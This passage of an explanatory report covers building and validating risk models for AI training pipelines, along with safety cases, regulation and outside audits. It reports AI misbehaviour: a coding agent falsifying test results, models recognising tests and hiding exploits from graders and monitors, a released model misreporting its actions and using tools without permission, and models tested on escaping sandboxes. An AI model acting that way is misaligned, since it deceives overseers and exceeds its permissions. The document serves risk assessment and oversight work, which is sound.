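The worked network needs only a spreadsheet. Larger ones, with distributions and repeated generations, need a program for each part of the work.

| Part | What the software has to do | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | Train matched models with and without a flaw | Open pipelines with data, code and checkpoints, such as Olmo 3 |
| Reward checks | Compare a flawed grader with a secure one | Countdown-Code and EleutherAI's library of exploits |
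| Tracing causes | Rank training examples by their likely influence | Research methods such as TRAK and LESS |
| Tests of one model | Run tasks many times and log every result | Inspect and the Petri tools |
| Tests of groups | Simulate many agents and measure a shared outcome | Separate research simulations, with no common format |
| Elicitation | Collect ranges and reasons over two rounds | Standard protocols for people; published prompts for language models |
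| Network and simulation | Store the probabilities, draw values and recalculate | General-purpose tools such as pgmpy and GeNIe |
| Joining the stages | Turn results from every other part into entries in the network | Apparently nothing ready-made |

The last row is the main gap. A test log may record that an agent misbehaved in 12 of 300 runs, but to use that result in the network, we also need to know which data, rewards and checkpoint produced the agent, and whether the same tests had influenced its training. At present, someone has to copy the numbers by hand, and these conditions are easily lost. A useful joining program would store each result with its count, the conditions it holds under, the size of the model and the number of independent training runs. It could then reject a miss rate measured only on models with sound rewards when the network requires the rate for models with flawed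 rewards.

Such a program would also need shared names for the steps that lead to harm. SaferAI was able to build nine models from the same parts because cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, from first entry to final damage. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, so two teams that study the same disposition may define it differently and produce numbers that can't be used in the same network.

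## Checking the risk model and using it in decisions

Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 1,000 for each model a developer trains, and another puts it at 1 in 100. If the developer trains 100 models and none causes serious harm, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.999¹⁰⁰ / 0.99¹⁰⁰). Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate such a risk model without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve this dilemma, but they identified several partial checks.

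### Predicting smaller events

An analyst can start by checking the model's predictions about frequent events. The coding agent's network predicts falsified results, missed falsifications and outages, and the company can count the first two within months. It should compare its counts with the separate predictions for a flawed reward and a sound one, rather than with their average. The network predicts about 680 falsified results a year under a flawed reward and about 40 under a sound one, with an average of 200 when weighted by the probability of each case. A count of 650 is therefore consistent with the network, while a count of 200 would suggest that something is wrong with it, because 200 is far from both predictions.

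Near misses test more of the causal chain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents, and it reports that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. For a risk model, each incident is a reason to raise the estimated miss rate of the old tests. Because the new tests were designed around these incidents, only later incidents can show whether the new tests miss less. Jackson and colleagues warn that few organisations document near misses well, and that sources often disagree about how much damage an incident did.

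An analyst can also backtest the risk model on past behaviour by giving it only what the developer knew on a certain date, then checking the probability it assigned to what happened next. For OpenAI's goblins, this would be the probability that a style reward would affect answers outside its own setting. Someone who doesn't know the story should build the network, because anyone who does will be tempted to draw the arrow that turned out to be right. The backtest should also include rewards that caused no trouble. Otherwise, a model that predicts trouble everywhere would score well.

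Predicting a training run in advance avoids the problem of hindsight. Before the run, the analyst writes down the probability that each of several behaviours will exceed a stated rate. One common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecasts for five behaviours are 80%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the first and third occur. The score is 0.18, compared with 0.24 for a forecaster who said 40% every time. Behaviours from one run may share a cause, so the analyst needs many runs before a difference of this size means much.

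OpenAI came close to this kind of test in August 2026. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. A developer that also recorded its predictions for the large run would learn how far to trust extrapolation from small runs, which is the least certain step in the calculation.

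The workshop's participants also suggested validating one part of a risk model at a time. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novices unrestricted access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a hacking challenge. The analyst can compare the result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the risk model. For a model of the training pipeline, a controlled training comparison can provide the same kind of check.

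These checks mostly concern the early links. A risk model might predict verbal habits and falsified tests well and still be wrong about sabotage, particularly if an AI system hides serious misbehaviour more carefully than minor faults.

### Varying the inputs and the structure

When there are few observed outcomes to check the model against, the analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to find out how much the result depends on guesses. This means varying one input at a time across its plausible range. An error in that input matters little if the result hardly moves, but if the conclusion changes, better evidence about that input would help most.

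Jackson and colleagues also mention Shapley values, which divide the total risk among its causes. A cause's value is the reduction in risk from repairing it, averaged over every possible order of repairs. In the worked network with two flaws, repairing the reward lowers the chance of harm by 426 in a million if it is done first, and by 360 if it is done after repairing the data. The average is 393, or 72% of the 546 in a million removed by both repairs. Adding the link from the reward to the tests raises this share to 85%. The reward ranks first in both versions, so the ranking is more stable than the shares. A stable ranking makes the model less vulnerable to bad inputs, but it can't show that the model describes the world correctly.

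Comparing risk models with different structures is a harder test, and the workshop came close to endorsing it for the whole field. Climate scientists and epidemiologists combine their models by Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted set of models.

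AI risk models have few outcomes to base such weights on. If the weights came from minor behaviours, the average might favour a model that predicts only those well. Averaging can also hide a disagreement that would have shown which assumption matters most, so an analyst should report the separate results too. Agreement between models is less reassuring when they share inputs. If three networks take their miss rate from the same set of tests, any errors in those tests will affect all three.

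Every model in the set may also leave out the same scenarios. Workshop participants thought that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound above the tolerable level gives the developer enough reason to stop, but one below that level doesn't show that the system is safe. Participants had no objective way to tell when a set of scenarios was complete enough. They also left open which standard of validation would be sufficient and how to combine models that disagree.

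### Decisions at each stage

Evidence is worth paying for only if some result would change a decision. Suppose a set of old task records would improve the coding agent by an amount worth $200,000, but has a 10% chance of instilling a habit that would cost $3 million. Admitting the records now would lose an expected $100,000, so the developer should leave them out. If a $50,000 training comparison could reliably reveal the habit, running it and admitting the records only if they proved harmless would gain an expected $130,000 (0.9 × $200,000 − $50,000).

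| Decision | Evidence that would change it | What should trigger a fresh estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a dataset | Matched runs in which the source raises the rate of an unwanted disposition; a fault in the teacher model that wrote it | New contributors or a new teacher; a different filter; use at a later training stage |
| Start or continue a reinforcement-learning run | High-scoring attempts that fail a secure check; signs that the model recognises tests | A changed grader; new tools; a sharp rise in exploits at a checkpoint; a hole in the sandbox |
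| Release a model | Misbehaviour in realistic tasks; a known training flaw that the tests could miss | New permissions; a serious incident; a more capable successor |
| Allow many agents to interact | Joint tests in which the group does worse than single-agent rates predict; failures that several reviewers share | More agents; a new mix of models; a new channel between them |

The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update a risk model, but participants generally agreed that it should be updated whenever the evidence changes. To help notice such changes, they suggested keeping a register that lists each assumption, the evidence for it and the level of confidence in it. The coding company's entry for its reviewer might read: "Misses 10% of falsified results; measured on 1,000 reports with the current versions of both models; invalid if either changes."

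Continuing a reinforcement-learning run is a separate decision from starting it, because each checkpoint provides new evidence. For instance, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's training went on, the model mentioned far more often that it was being tested, so an estimate based on clean tests of an early checkpoint would have been out of date by the end.

In September 2026, OpenAI reversed its decision to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two ways, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which makes sense if the problems arose in post-training. If the base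 model contributed to them, they could return, so OpenAI would need to test it under a different post-training process before relying on it.

An AI model can also be acceptable at one stage and too risky at the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the outside world, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. A risk model therefore needs a separate estimate for each stage, based on the barriers in place at that stage.

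OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. If a team succeeds, the developer should redo the estimate for every run in that environment, because the earlier estimate assumed the agents were isolated.

### From risk model to safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, including training.

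For the coding agent, the main claim might be that another week of training carries an acceptable risk. The developer could support it with three narrower claims: the grader rarely rewards cheating, the monitors catch most of the remaining cheating, and the sandbox contains the agent. A risk model gives each claim a probability. It can also show that a single cause, such as the agent's ability to detect monitoring, would undermine two of the claims.

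Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should inform safety cases but can't be replaced by them. The developer writes a safety case to support a conclusion, without trying to map every scenario or estimate its likelihood. A risk model doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

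The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the technical side:

- Alignment: AI agents and people review the training data, and developers adjust graders to penalise exploits. They also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress.
- Containment: developers attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run, and store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
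- Monitoring: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the safety case is reviewed. Someone who did not write the case independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause with targeted experiments, including ablations, which remove one suspected factor at a time. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers.

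The ablations and the record of later uses would help a pipeline analyst most. Ablations could supply the causal evidence missing from OpenAI's account of the goblins, and the record would show where a flaw might have entered the next generation.

The proposal also has weaknesses. It covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Penalising exploits may also teach a model to hide them. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this problem by keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders, so that training doesn't reward it for disguising that reasoning. Having several reviewers with vetoes adds less protection if they all rely on the same mistaken estimate. All the named reviewers also work for the company that wants the run to succeed.

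### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and following its Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Providers may also show compliance by other means, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models or order recalls.

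Measure 3.3 of the Code covers systemic risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues report that signatories are asked to both model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but that the Code doesn't define these methods and there is no consensus on what they are. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Otherwise, signatories will often have to use at least the state of the art. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists analysis of training data among the sources for a risk assessment, so the Code appears to extend to earlier stages of the pipeline.

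California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risks", then publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. Jackson and colleagues summarise a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures set the size of the harm but not the probability at which a developer must act, and the law leaves most of the method open. A developer could apparently comply with either set of rules using a risk model that starts from the finished AI model.

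OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the company's European and Californian duties in one process. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models used internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. A model still in training may fall outside the framework, a gap that safety cases for training could fill.

### Access for outside assessors

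Outsiders can see the data, rewards and checkpoints of a closed model only if the developer agrees. Without that access, an assessor of the coding agent could still measure how often it falsifies results, compare released versions, and run the same tasks with and without signs that it is being tested. Experiments on open models could suggest how often a known reward flaw leads a model to falsify results. But the assessor couldn't find out whether this agent's reward had the flaw, test its earlier checkpoints, or retrain it without the suspected cause.

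OpenAI opened some of this material in November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors receive checkpoints, source code, training data and other internal resources as each evaluation requires. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months on four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
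- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims correspond closely to the reward, testing, deployment and monitoring links of a pipeline model.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

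The main argument for wider access is that developers have a commercial interest in a low risk estimate, and outsiders can't check the early links without training records. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, though the survey didn't measure whether they are.

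Wider access also has drawbacks. Detailed attack scenarios could help attackers, and each additional person with access to checkpoints makes a leak more likely. A developer that discloses a risk before it has a remedy may also face lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings for the public and detailed parameters for trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure may often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. Some also proposed legal protection for developers that report risks in good faith.

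They also wanted to bar organisations from auditing developers they provide services to. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on the reward-seeking experiments. Joint research isn't necessarily a service, but readers of Apollo's reports should know about the collaboration. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills to establish a framework for independent evaluations and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

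### The dispute over false precision

Some critics think that quantifying AI risk does more harm than good. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that engineers developed techniques such as fault trees for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a design change will remove. In her view, treating them as random won't reveal the design fault. She also argues that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their safety without first defining their operating conditions.

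This objection only partly applies to a pipeline model. A flawed reward is a systematic fault, and the 25% in the coding example expresses the analyst's uncertainty about whether that fault exists, not the rate at which sound rewards break down. Analysts can also use the model to examine the design, by estimating what would happen if the developer corrected the reward. Khlaaf's point about conditions of use still holds, because an agent that rarely meets a trigger in one company may meet it every day in another. An estimate should therefore specify the tasks, tools and permissions it assumes.

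Kasirzadeh (2024) objects in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that companies set specific quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. Workshop participants had a related worry that, when data are sparse, a more detailed risk model can look more accurate while depending more heavily on weak assumptions.

Defenders of quantification reply that ranking fixes requires less accuracy than setting thresholds. In the worked network, the estimated range for the probability of harm was too wide to show whether the model met a limit of 1 in 1,000, but repairing the reward nearly always ranked above repairing the data. The reply is sound, but a ranking covers only the causes included in the risk model, and even the best repair on the list may leave too much risk.

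Developers can combine estimates with fixed rules for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues found both in all five industries they examined, from nuclear power to finance, though they caution that the opacity of AI models makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A developer can adopt that rule without estimating how often a model would misuse the connection, but it still has to test whether the sandbox blocks access.
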